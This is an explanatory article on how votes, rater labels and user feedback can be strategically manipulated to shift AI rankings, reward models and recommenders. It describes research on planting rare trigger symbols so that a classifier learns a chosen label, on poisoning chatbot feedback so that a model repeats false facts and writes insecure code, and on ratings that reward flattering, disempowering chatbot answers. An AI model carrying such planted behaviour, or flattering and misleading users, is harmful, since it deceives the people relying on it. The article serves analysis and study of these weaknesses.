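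Two other changes help readers judge the ranking. Arena has published the software that calculates the scores, along with part of its voting data. It also now gives each model a "rank spread", the best and worst places the model could have given the uncertainty in all the scores. If A and B are nearly tied for first, the spread shows that either could be the leader. A few votes therefore matter less to readers who check the spread, but this doesn't help those who only look at who is first. Huang and colleagues found that rankings based on such intervals can be fragile too, since removing a few votes sometimes meant that a model was no longer the sole leader.

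### Who relies on the ranking

AI companies are the most visible users of these rankings. The Next Web reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their Arena ranks when they launch models. AI developers and other businesses also pay Arena for detailed analyses of its users' votes. By June 2026 this service had annualized revenue of $100 million, and in October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*. False votes could therefore affect both a model's publicity and decisions about how to improve it.

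There are few similar alternatives. Yupp, a start-up that also let the public choose between models, closed in March 2026. Scale AI, which sells data for training AI, publishes SEAL Showdown, a ranking based on human votes.

Gamblers also rely on Arena. Polymarket's *Best AI model on June 20* (2026) let people bet on which model would be first in Arena's ranking that day. If the other tie-breaking rules failed to separate two models, the one whose name came first alphabetically would win. Because such a bet pays out on a single leader, however small the lead, it gives people a reason to care about differences that Arena treats as uncertain. Bettors staked only a few thousand dollars on the favourite in this market, but another Polymarket question, about whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of June, attracted about $1.8 million.

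### Whether anybody has tried it

Nobody appears to have publicly documented a coordinated campaign by human voters to raise a model's Arena ranking. In January 2025 Arena's developers wrote that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. An anonymous forum user has since claimed to have manipulated it with automated votes and profited from bets on the result. Arena's side replied that its protections would filter out such votes, and no public evidence shows whether they counted. Even if the claim is true, one person voting through a program is closer to using fake accounts than to advising voters.

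The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that campaigns don't happen. Outsiders can see far less of the voting records than Arena can, and real people who had agreed to vote for a model would look much like people who honestly preferred it. A small campaign's effect would also be hard to distinguish from chance.

There is better evidence that companies have influenced the ranking without false votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that a few companies had tested several private versions of a model on Arena and could choose which scores to publish. One company tested 27 versions before a release. If 27 equally good versions each received 1,000 honest votes, the highest score would typically be about 20 points too high by chance.

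Arena replied that it offers private testing to every company as far as its capacity allows, and that larger companies submit more models because they develop more. This answers the complaint about unequal treatment better than the one about selective scores. Under its current policy, Arena still lets companies test several versions, but it treats a score from private testing as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. The new votes should remove most of the luck from the score, while the company keeps any real advantage from choosing a better version, which is presumably what a ranking should reward.

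## Hired raters whose comparisons train a model

Votes on Arena change a model's place in a ranking. AI companies also pay people to compare answers and then train a model on their choices, which changes how the model behaves. Hired raters are in some ways easier to advise than Arena's voters, because they only have to recognise a kind of answer, not an anonymous model, and their employer already tells them what to prefer.

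### From one comparison to a trained model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get a refund on a train ticket, and it drafts a short answer and a long one. The reward model currently scores the long answer 1 point higher, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives the short one a 27% chance of winning. If a rater picks the short one, the training software adjusts the reward model to make that choice more probable. As on Arena, a less likely choice has a larger effect, so this adjustment has a strength of 0.73, compared with 0.27 in the other direction if the rater had picked the long answer.

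On Arena, each model has its own score, but a reward model calculates every answer's score from the same internal numbers, so adjusting it to fit one comparison also changes its scores for other answers. If the adjustment makes it favor shorter answers, it may also give higher scores to short answers on other topics, such as gardening, and reinforcement learning then makes the chatbot produce more of them. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, as Coyne (2026) explains in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*.

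One comparison among many thousands changes the model very little. But "choose the shorter answer" is a simple instruction that applies to almost every pair, and everyone who follows it pushes the model toward shorter answers.

### Reward learning as a Borda count

Raters disagree, and a standard reward model has no information about who made which comparison. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that, under idealised conditions, such a model ranks answers by their Borda count.

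Suppose the 23 voters from the earlier examples are raters, and each compares every pair of three answers, A, B and C, to the same prompt. C wins 25 comparisons, B wins 24 and A wins 20, the same as their Borda points. As in Arena, the scores are fitted so that each answer's expected wins equal its actual wins. Every pair is compared equally often, so a higher score always means more expected wins. The scores therefore rank C first, B second and A third.

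| Answer | Wins | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| C | 25 | 0.12 |
| B | 24 | 0.06 |
| A | 20 | −0.17 |

The reward model predicts from these scores that 51% of raters prefer C to B, but 13 of the 23 raters (57%) prefer B. Training to maximize reward will still push the chatbot towards C.

The nine raters who rank the answers B, C, A therefore have the same reason to misreport as in the Borda election, and the same risk of overshooting. Each has to give only one false answer, choosing A over C, in a comparison that doesn't include her favourite, B.

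Comparisons also leave out how much a rater cares. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on its customers' feedback, and most of the customers are well off. Suppose 80% of them find information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, slightly annoying and value it at −1, while the other 20% badly need it and value it at +10. The average value is +1.2, but four out of five comparisons go against the information, so the assistant learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone. (Standard reward learning does rank answers by average value if raters' disagreements are equally random for every answer.)

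The low-income customers couldn't gain by lying if there were only two possible answers, since this is a majority vote. They might gain with three or more, and they would have a more sympathetic reason to lie than most strategic voters do.

The Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn evenly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) drops the last assumption. It studies linear reward models, which score an answer by adding up its features with fixed weights, and finds that they can't reproduce the Borda count. They can even contradict a preference that every rater shares. In one example, all the raters prefer an answer to a near-copy of it, but the fitted model ranks the copy higher because the weights that best explain the large differences between other answers happen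 to favor the copy.

Real reward models are more flexible than linear ones but can't score every answer independently, so an adviser couldn't count on Borda tactics working exactly. Raters would still have reasons to misreport, but it would be harder to work out which false comparisons help.

### One rater against nine

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) models raters who try to influence the trained system. An answer's value to a rater is a weighted sum of its features, and each rater has her own weights. Choices between answers are partly random, as in the Bradley–Terry model, but a rater who values one answer 9 points more than another picks it practically every time. A strategic rater chooses as if she had different weights, to get a system she values more under her real ones.

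Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example with two raters, one who cares only about the first of two features and one who cares only about the second. Behaviour A has half a unit of each feature, while behaviour B has three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. If both raters are honest, the system learns A, which is worth 1 to the two raters combined, compared with 0.75 for B, and each rater gets 0.5. If the first rater pretends to dislike the second feature, the system learns B, which raises that rater's value to 0.75 and lowers the other's to zero.

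A more damaging lie involves a feature that nobody cares about. Suppose nine raters want accurate answers and the tenth only wants answers to mention chess, all with a weight of 1. No rater cares whether an answer rhymes. The numbers here are illustrative, but the construction is Kleine Buening and colleagues':

| Answer | Accuracy | Chess | Rhyme | True total value | Total if the tenth rater lies |
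|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 8.91 | 8.91 |
| Rhyming | 0 | 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.1 | 8.955 |

The tenth rater picks the rhyming answer every time, as if rhyme had a weight of 9. The system learns to rhyme, so the tenth rater gets a benefit of 0.1 instead of nothing, and the other nine lose all of theirs. The lie works because the method treats consistent choices as a sign of strong preference. Honest raters with mild preferences sometimes choose the other answer, so one rater who always makes the same choice can outweigh all nine.

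This example applies to a method designed for raters who disagree, which estimates each rater's weights separately and then adds them up. A standard reward model instead pools all the comparisons. If these ten raters compared the two answers directly, the plain one would still win about 66% of the time, so pooling would probably limit the damage in this case.

### What a strategyproof method would cost

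Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* raters, any strategyproof training method loses at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the attainable value in the worst case. With ten raters, that loss is at least 90%.

The proof turns the training method into a voting rule, so that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies and a method that doesn't use chance needs a dictator if more than two behaviours can win. Suppose that is rater 1, and the raters value two behaviours like this:

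| Behaviour | Rater 1 | Each of the other nine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.99 | 1 | 9.99 |

The method has to choose A, which provides only a tenth of the value of B. It can't take into account that rater 1 barely minds B. If it did, a rater who knew this could pretend to dislike her second choice to keep it from winning.

Choosing a rater at random doesn't help. Suppose each of the ten raters has a different favourite, worth 1 to her and almost nothing to the others, and all ten value the same compromise at 0.99. The compromise is worth 9.9 in total, but following a randomly chosen rater always selects someone's favourite, worth about 1 in total. The only other component Gibbard's result on chance allows is a choice between two behaviours fixed in advance. When there are many possible behaviours, a fixed pair is unlikely to include the compromise.

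The bound describes the worst case, so ten real raters wouldn't necessarily lose 90% of the value. If all ten have the same favourite, following one of them loses nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues also propose a median-based method that, under extra assumptions, nearly removes the incentive to lie.

Their strategic raters also know more than a hired rater usually would. The tenth rater in the rhyme example knows which features the method uses, what the other raters want and how the method combines their choices. A hired rater usually sees only two answers and some instructions. But somebody with access to the reward model could work out the best lie, and raters could easily follow advice such as "always choose the one that rhymes."

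An experiment on corrupted labels gives a rough idea of how many raters would have to follow such advice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models of different sizes on data with varying shares of corrupted labels. It took between a sixth and a third of the labels to halve the reward signal, which means at least one rater in six if all raters do the same amount of work. Results on the usual accuracy test hardly changed, so a company that relied on it might not notice. But Wu measured general damage to the reward model, and an adviser who wanted to change only how a chatbot talks about one topic could probably do so with far fewer labels.

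### How instructions change the labels

Employers routinely give raters advice, and it can change their labels a great deal. The guidelines for raters on *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public set of comparisons, included penalising answers in the wrong language and checking whether code had enough comments.

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 people into three groups and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree.

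| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Telling raters that criteria existed made no difference unless they could read the details. Raters who had the full guidelines mostly applied them instead of their own opinions. They complied at a much higher rate than voters did with any adviser in the earlier examples, probably because they had accepted a job that consisted of following instructions.

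The purpose of a question affects the answers. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, asked some people whether pictures of meals had features such as high sugar content. Others read a school rule against those features and said whether each meal broke it. The experiment also covered clothes, dogs and online comments, with 2,000 items of each kind and 20 people per item in each group. The factual answers implied more violations than people reported when they judged the rules directly. The average difference per item, in either direction, was about 10 percentage points for clothes and comments and 20 for meals and dogs. Models trained on the factual answers predicted too many violations.

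People seem to be more lenient when they know that their answer is a verdict. This shows that raters respond to what their labels are for, but it isn't strategic voting, since nobody in the experiment had a result to influence.

Raters may often have no firm opinion, which would help explain why instructions matter so much. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people make up many of these preferences on the spot, using whatever cues the task provides. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

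Companies can't avoid the problem by replacing raters with language models. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) found that changes in task design shifted seven language models' labels 1.4 times as much as people's for offensive language and 1.9 times as much for hate speech. The same change could also shift two models' labels in opposite directions.

### From changed labels to a changed reward

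Differences in labels affect users only if they change the trained model. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) randomly assigned people to five versions of a labelling task for hate speech and offensive language, then trained a separate model on each version's labels. The models' predictions differed considerably.

Siththaranjan and colleagues found a large difference in reward models for chatbots. They trained the models on comparisons published by Anthropic, in which raters had judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

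| Training comparisons | Reward model prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The reward model trained on harmlessness did no better than chance at identifying a helpful answer. The instructions surely explain much of the difference, but they may not explain all of it, because the raters judged different conversations in the two sets.

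Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, changed how people reported their preferences without changing their goals. Participants watched pairs of short paths in a simple driving game and said which they preferred. The vehicle lost 1 point for each move and gained 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants could judge a path by the points it collected or by its regret, meaning how far its decisions fell short of the best possible play. A path that detours for coins can collect more points than one that heads for the destination but hasn't arrived yet, even though heading there is the better decision.

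A learning algorithm has to assume one of these standards, and it may learn the wrong reward if people use the other. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore tried to get people to use the standard the algorithm assumed. They displayed the relevant number beside each path, trained people to calculate it, or just changed the question. They judged the learned reward by how often it led to nearly perfect play.

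| Intervention | Standard | People advised / not advised | Labels moved towards the standard | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the number | Points | 39 / 42 | Yes | Better |
| Display the number | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Better |
| Training | Points | 10 / 10 | Yes | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Better |
| Training in a different game | Points | 10 / 10 | Yes | Better |
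| Training in a different game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Better |
| "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Points | 9 / 9 | Slightly | Better |
| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | 9 / 9 | Slightly (could be chance) | Better |

The unadvised groups in the question experiment were asked "Which path do you prefer?" Labels from just nine people who read a different question led to a better learned reward. But most of the groups were tiny, and the researchers judged the learned rewards by looking at graphs rather than with a statistical test. In one case the reward improved although the labels hadn't changed, which suggests that the results were partly luck.

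Advice also had unintended effects. In a version of the game with random teleportation, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues worded a question to move people towards a third standard, the expected final result, but the only significant shift was towards regret. When people learned to calculate regret in one game and then judged another, they reported more trouble concentrating, and the training had no effect on their labels.

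This is close to strategic advice, because the participants changed what they reported while their goals stayed the same. But the researchers wanted the algorithm to learn those goals more accurately, whereas a strategic adviser wants it to learn something that suits the adviser or the raters better.

### Colleagues and AI assistants

Raters can also get advice from each other. Coyne describes how OpenAI's researchers answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room while training InstructGPT, an early RLHF model. Anthropic had a Slack channel for the same purpose. These channels make labels more consistent, but a mistaken or self-interested answer can reach the whole group at once. The resulting shared errors don't cancel out the way individual errors tend to when a reward model combines thousands of comparisons.

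Checks for agreement may stop one badly advised rater but not a well-organised group. HelpSteer3-Preference collected three to five ratings for each pair, including how much better one answer was, and kept the three that agreed most. Suppose five honest raters would all call an answer slightly better, worth 1 point, and a colleague persuades some of them to call it much better, worth 3:

| Raters who exaggerate | Average of all five | Average of the three kept |
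|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 3 |

The filter removes the exaggeration completely if one or two raters follow the advice. If three do, it removes the honest ratings instead.

Most advice that raters give each other is probably about keeping the job. OpenAI preferred raters who agreed with its researchers at least 75% of the time, so a helpful colleague might explain what the researchers like. A rater who follows this advice is voting strategically in a sense, but she does it to get her next contract and may not care how the chatbot behaves.

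AI assistants can advise every rater on a project. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) tested such help by having the same people label three similar sets of comparisons. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels improved the reward model's score by 0.4 points. Notes on each task and guidelines, generated by a language model, increased the gain to 1.1 points. When the raters could also use search engines and leading language models, the gain was 3.2 points. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the language models from that of the search engines, which can improve labels by letting raters check facts.

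HelpSteer3-Preference, by contrast, banned raters from using language models, though they could check facts in other ways. The ban protects the independence of their labels. If every rater asked the same assistant, its preferences could be counted once for each rater, much as voters who consult the same chatbot could become a bloc without anyone organising them.

People pick up biases from AI systems. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, a biased assistant influenced how people classified images. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, 50 people repeatedly gave their judgment and saw the response of a biased AI system, which they believed was another person. The share of "more sad" judgments rose from 50.5% in the first round to 55.3% in the last. Neither experiment involved ratings of chatbots, but a rater who reads hundreds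 of confident, neatly formatted answers may similarly come to expect that style.

Raters might not notice that somebody had influenced them. In Wu's experiment, people compared pieces of text, and the researcher secretly swapped some of their choices. The participants missed 91% of the swaps. Raters might therefore also accept an assistant's incorrect summary of their opinions.

### Instruction or steering

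Whether an instruction is legitimate depends on what the ratings are supposed to represent. Coyne distinguishes three possibilities. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about facts or public opinion. Or they may have authority of their own, as a representative group that decides how the system should behave.

A company might tell its raters to prefer answers that avoid political opinions. If the raters are there to apply the company's judgment, this is ordinary management, and the company can overrule any rater who gets it wrong. OpenAI's researchers described InstructGPT this way, openly saying they were aligning the model to their own preferences. If the company wants to know what the public prefers, the same instruction biases the evidence. If the raters are supposed to decide, the instruction is like a government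 telling an independent jury what verdict to reach.

Whether it is acceptable for raters to advise each other can also depend on how much authority they have. When a company has hired raters to apply its policy, a rater who secretly organises others against the guidelines is undermining the company. But if the raters have real authority, trying to win colleagues over could be normal politics, as it is in a legislature.

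It is often unclear whose judgment raters are reporting. OpenAI told its raters to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that they could have interpreted this according to company policy, public opinion or their own views. With no obvious sincere answer, it is hard to say when a rater is being insincere.

The worst case in Coyne's account is a company that guides its raters closely and then presents the result as the judgment of independent people. Publishing the guidelines would make this harder. Röttger and colleagues argue that outsiders can read and challenge detailed written guidelines, which is rarely possible with an answer given in a private chat room.

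### Whether raters misreport on purpose

There appears to be no public case of hired raters lying about their preferences to influence a chatbot. Siththaranjan et al. and Kleine Buening et al. prove that raters can have a reason to lie, but neither team tested whether people do. Outsiders would have trouble finding a case, since companies seldom publish who gave which label, and honest raters disagree so often that a dishonest one might not stand out.

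*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports the closest evidence, from five experiments with the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. About 200 to 300 people took part in each experiment, for payouts of $1 to $6, according to WashU Arts & Sciences' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Those who believed their decisions would train an AI system insisted on a fair share more often, even when it cost them money.

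The participants changed their behaviour, at their own expense, to influence what an AI system would learn. But rejecting an unfair offer isn't quite a false report, because they may really have disliked unfairness. They also continued to behave this way after learning that their decisions no longer trained anything, so part of the change was probably habit.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite this work, along with a 2025 study by Treiman and others, as evidence that people sometimes override their own judgment to teach a model the norms they want it to have. Participants in the bargaining game did this without anyone suggesting it. Hired raters have less reason to try, because each contributes a tiny share of the labels and could lose work by disagreeing with the guidelines. An adviser could increase their influence by organising many of them, but they would still risk losing work.

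## Users who coordinate their clicks and ratings

Companies also train software on data from people they never hired. Anyone who makes a playlist, rates a film or gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up may be supplying this data. One user's data makes almost no difference, but many users can agree on what to supply.

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard model of this kind of coordination. An adviser recruits a fraction *α* of a platform's users and gives them all the same rule for changing their data. The company then trains its system on the changed and unchanged data together. The group's success, *S*(*α*), depends on the fraction recruited, and its critical mass is the smallest *α* that achieves a chosen level of success.

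### Planting a rare signal

Suppose a website for freelancers uses software to tag résumés with skills. A group of freelancers add an unusual symbol to their résumés and label them all "programmer". If the software learns to connect the symbol with the label, it will tag anyone who uses the symbol as a programmer. The group's success is the share of all résumés that would get the label if their owners added the symbol.

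Hardt and colleagues proved a minimum for this success. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, give a more general version, which for a single group becomes:

S(α) ≥ 1 − ξ · (Δ + 2ε)/(1 − 2ε) · (1 − α)/α

- ξ is the share of ordinary résumés that already contain the symbol.
- Δ is the furthest that the chosen label trails the most common one among such résumés, as a difference between two proportions.
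- ε measures how far the software falls short of the best possible classifier. At zero, it always picks the most common label for résumés of a given kind.
- (1 − α)/α is the number of non-participants for each participant.

(The formula in the original paper had different ε terms, which Hardt and colleagues corrected in 2024.)

For example, suppose 500 of 100,000 users take part, about 50 of the others already use the symbol, and none of those 50 has the chosen label. With perfect software, the formula guarantees success of 1 − 0.0005 × 199, or about 90%. At worst, each of the 50 cancels out one participant with an otherwise similar résumé, which leaves 450 of the 500. The other 99,450 users have no effect because their résumés don't contain the symbol. This group can pick a symbol that hardly anyone else uses, whereas followers in a large election have to overcome a lead among all the voters.

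Hardt and colleagues tested the idea offline on almost 30,000 real résumés, with more than 2,000 training runs. Changing fewer than 100 résumés was enough for nearly perfect success. When participants could change their résumés but not the labels, they needed a few hundred, because only people who already had the right label could help. Better-trained software was easier to influence because it learned the rare connection more reliably.

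### Where to put a song

Streaming services recommend songs to continue a playlist. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, studied how fans could get a new song recommended more often. Each fan adds the song to one playlist and changes nothing else, so the only decision is where in the playlist to put it.

The recommender learns which songs tend to follow which. Thousands of songs follow any big hit, so a few fans can't make a new song stand out by placing it after one. But nearly half the songs in the data appear only once, so under one rule, each fan puts the new song directly after the rarest song in the playlist. Under another rule, which works better for large groups, each fan puts it directly before a popular song, so that many playlists connect it with similar music.

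The researchers used a recommender that the streaming service Deezer had deployed, but trained it themselves on a million Spotify playlists from 2010 to 2017. They measured amplification, which is the share of test playlists for which the system recommended the song, divided by the share of playlists the group controlled.

| Playlists in the group | Amplification, after the rarest song | Amplification, random position | Test playlists that got the song, after the rarest song |
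|---|---|---|---|
| about 200 (0.02%) | 22.8 | 0 | 0.5% |
| about 1,000 (0.1%) | 16.4 | 3.4 | 1.6% |
| about 2,000 (0.2%) | 10.7 | 4.3 | 2.1% |

Groups with as few as 60 playlists achieved an amplification of up to 25, about 40 times that of an average song that appeared equally often. Putting the song at the same position in every playlist had almost no effect. With the popular-song rule, a group that controlled 2% of playlists got its song recommended for about a fifth of the test playlists.

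An adviser could send every fan the same message and still get a different change from each, because the right position for the song depends on the fan's playlist. This avoids much of the private messaging that tailored ballots require. Fans need to know which songs are rare, but public stream counts are good enough. Using Spotify's 2024 counts, a group with 1% of playlists achieved over 85% of the amplification possible with complete information, even though the playlists were at least seven years older than the counts.

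Other listeners' recommendations got only slightly worse. Even when a group had more than 3% of playlists, the new song replaced a relevant one in fewer than 15% of the times it was recommended, and no particular artist suffered much.

### Raising ratings for other people's benefit

Some users try to improve other people's recommendations. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, and 32 had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what others saw. On TikTok, readers have organised to boost books by marginalised authors.

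Fedorova and colleagues model a recommender that finds the main patterns in people's ratings and ignores the weak ones. Suppose 100 people rate a popular book 5 and a niche book 0, and four others do the reverse. The popular pattern has a strength (its singular value) of 50, and the niche one has 10. If the recommender ignores anything below 15, it recommends the popular book to everybody, including the four who have no interest in it.

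Now some of the 100 agree to rate the niche book 3:

| Participants | Strength of the weaker pattern | Book the four readers get |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | Popular |
| 25 | 16.2 | Niche |
| 50 | 17.2 | Niche |
| 75 | 14.8 | Popular |
| 100 | 8.5 | Popular |

With 25 or 50 participants, the four readers get the book they want, and the participants still get the popular one because they rate it higher. With 75 or more, the plan fails because nearly everyone who likes the popular book also seems to like the niche one, so the recommender can't tell the two tastes apart. This resembles overshooting in an election, except that the extra participants waste their effort without leaving anyone worse off than under honest ratings.

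The size of the false rating matters too. If 50 participants rated the niche book 2, the pattern would still be too weak, and if they rated it above 5, they would start getting it themselves.

Fedorova and colleagues prove that, under stricter conditions than this example meets, such a campaign helps the targeted readers and harms no one. The participants gain only if they care at least a little about those readers. The platform benefits if it values accurate recommendations. It also benefits if it values engagement, almost by definition, because the extra ratings are engagement. Advertisers might be less happy with clicks from people who don't like what they click on.

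To test the idea on more realistic data, Fedorova and colleagues trained a small language model to recommend books using records from the website Goodreads. They then altered the records of 80% of the users who liked the most popular books, as if each had added one of ten little-known books to their shelf. Before the change, the model recommended each little-known book to between 7% and 58% of the test users who really wanted it. Afterwards, it recommended each one to at least 90% of them, and its overall accuracy barely fell. Each book had only 10 to 26 such test users, but the improvement is too large to be luck. The bigger problem is that no real campaign could expect 80% participation. The researchers think smaller groups would also succeed but didn't test any.

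### Several groups at once

Several campaigns may run on a platform at the same time, and their organisers may not know about each other. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) repeated the résumé experiment with two groups, each inserting its own character every 20 words. A group that succeeded nearly 100% of the time alone could drop to about 25% when the other group also acted.

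Two groups conflict when they use the same character for different labels, but Karan and colleagues also found a conflict between groups with different characters and different labels. The software had never seen either character before and converted both into the same internal code, so the groups were unknowingly using the same signal for different labels. One of them needed nearly twice as many participants as the other to succeed. Groups that wanted the same label did about as well together as alone.

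The 2025 formula by Battiloro and colleagues includes a penalty for such conflicts. If the software is perfect, the penalty equals the overlap between the signals multiplied by the ratio of rival participants to the group's own. If two equal groups want different labels and 5% of the rival's data carries the first group's signal, the first group's guarantee falls by 5 percentage points. If the signals overlap completely, as the two characters did, the guarantee falls by 100 points, so the group is guaranteed nothing. Groups that want the same label don't count as rivals.

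A group can't easily calculate this penalty without knowing what the others are doing. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) therefore derives guarantees that a group can calculate from its own data and whatever it knows about the others. Groups that know less get weaker guarantees. The guarantees held when the researchers trained classifiers on artificial data and on US Census data.

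Karan and colleagues also simulated groups of 10 to 50 people who gave chosen films the highest or lowest possible rating. Two groups promoting different films helped each other, as did two groups demoting different films. A promoting group and a demoting group hindered each other, even when their members had very different tastes and targeted different films.

### Agreement across viewpoints in Community Notes

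Some systems try to prevent one large group from deciding the result. On the social network X, users can write a note that adds context to a misleading post, and other users rate whether the note is helpful. The system, called Community Notes, displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it well. Meta uses the same core method, which predicts each rating as:

rating = μ + i<sub>u</sub> + i<sub>n</sub> + f<sub>u</sub> · f<sub>n</sub>

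Here μ is the average rating, i<sub>u</sub> is the rater's generosity, and i<sub>n</sub> is the note's helpfulness. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint by the note's slant, so it is high when the two match. The software finds the values that best fit all the ratings, and a note needs an i<sub>n</sub> above 0.40 to appear. If only one political side likes a note, the last term accounts for most of its support and i<sub>n</sub> stays low.

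X's Community Notes favors notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree, which makes numbers alone less useful. But the software infers a rater's viewpoint only from past ratings, so a coordinated group could pass for people who disagree. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) used X's public records to calculate how much such a group could achieve. Fewer than ten extra ratings could have pushed up to 10.7% of recent notes with below-median scores over the threshold. The share was about 30% among all notes below the threshold, many of which were already close to it, and zero among those with the lowest scores.

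In rare cases, a "not helpful" rating could raise a note's score, much as ranking a candidate higher can hurt that candidate under instant runoff.

The researchers simulated the manipulation using real ratings. Their calculation left out most of X's other safeguards and the ratings that ordinary users would add once a note appeared, so manipulating a real note would probably be harder. Five of the seven researchers work or have worked on Community Notes, and X introduced a countermeasure before they published.

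Coordinated raters could also keep helpful notes from appearing. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published software on ratings from 10,750 simulated people. When about 12% of them marked down every note they thought helpful, no helpful note appeared, even without coordination. A group of 5% to 20% of raters that targeted only notes with a particular slant could suppress those notes.

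X's software removes raters who keep disagreeing with the final verdicts. In the simulation, this worked well until dishonest raters made up about 12% of all raters and began to change the verdicts. The agreement filter for hired raters in HelpSteer3-Preference had the same weakness.

Truong and colleagues' figures depend heavily on how they modelled the raters. In their main simulations, more than 40% of helpful notes failed to appear even when every rater was honest, so the system has a large problem even without a coordinated campaign. They cite reports of politically motivated down-rating on the real platform, but neither study measures how often people coordinate there.

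### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down for chatbots

Many chatbots let users mark an answer as good or bad, and some companies use these marks in training. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one user could exploit this. In laboratory experiments on two small open models, feedback from a single simulated user led the model to repeat invented facts and false financial news to other people, and to write insecure code. The model's general abilities hardly changed, so a routine test might not reveal the problem.

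In the main experiments, the hostile feedback made up a tenth of 2,000 training examples. A company with millions of users would have far more honest feedback, and could filter the feedback it receives. Hillel and colleagues reply that, in earlier research on corrupted training data, the number of bad examples mattered more than their share. They didn't test a deployed chatbot, so it is unclear whether this applies to a large company's feedback.

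*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined uncoordinated feedback, in the form of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Users rated conversations more favourably than average when the conversations could disempower them, for instance by distorting their beliefs. Training on such ratings could therefore encourage disempowering behaviour. The ratings covered whole conversations, so they don't show which answers users liked or whether they would have preferred a better one.

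An adviser who wanted a chatbot to flatter its users might need very few followers, since many users would already favor flattering answers in their clicks and ratings. Making the chatbot blunter would mean counteracting that feedback.

### A bargaining tool or a way to take over

Hardt and colleagues see coordination as a way for workers and consumers to gain some power over platforms that control what they earn or see. A few hundred freelancers who change their résumés together might have influence that one acting alone does not. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner make a similar case for new musicians. In their data, a tenth of artists received 80% of the recommendations, so fans who promote an unknown singer are changing a ranking that was already very unequal.

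The same methods would work for people with less sympathetic aims. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that a popular artist could use the playlist rules to become even more popular, and that one person with many playlists could also use them. If 60 playlists can change what a million listeners hear, those listeners have some reason to object, regardless of which artist benefits.

Karan and colleagues dislike the usual terms "attackers" and "defenders", because they assume that the system is worth defending. That is a fair objection, but it doesn't make every campaign legitimate. As with hired raters, a lot depends on what the data is supposed to represent. Moving a song within a playlist isn't lying to anybody. But someone who rates a Community Note helpful is vouching for it to strangers, so a group that fakes agreement between political opponents deceives everyone who reads the note.

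In a data strike, users bargain with a company by openly withholding their data until it meets their demands. A hidden symbol in a résumé works best if the company never notices it, so it gives the group using it influence but nothing to negotiate with.

Both kinds of campaign have to persuade people to join. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) lists free-riding among the classic obstacles to collective action, and the résumé scheme is especially vulnerable to it. A freelancer who hears about the symbol can wait until others have trained the software, then add the symbol and get the same label.

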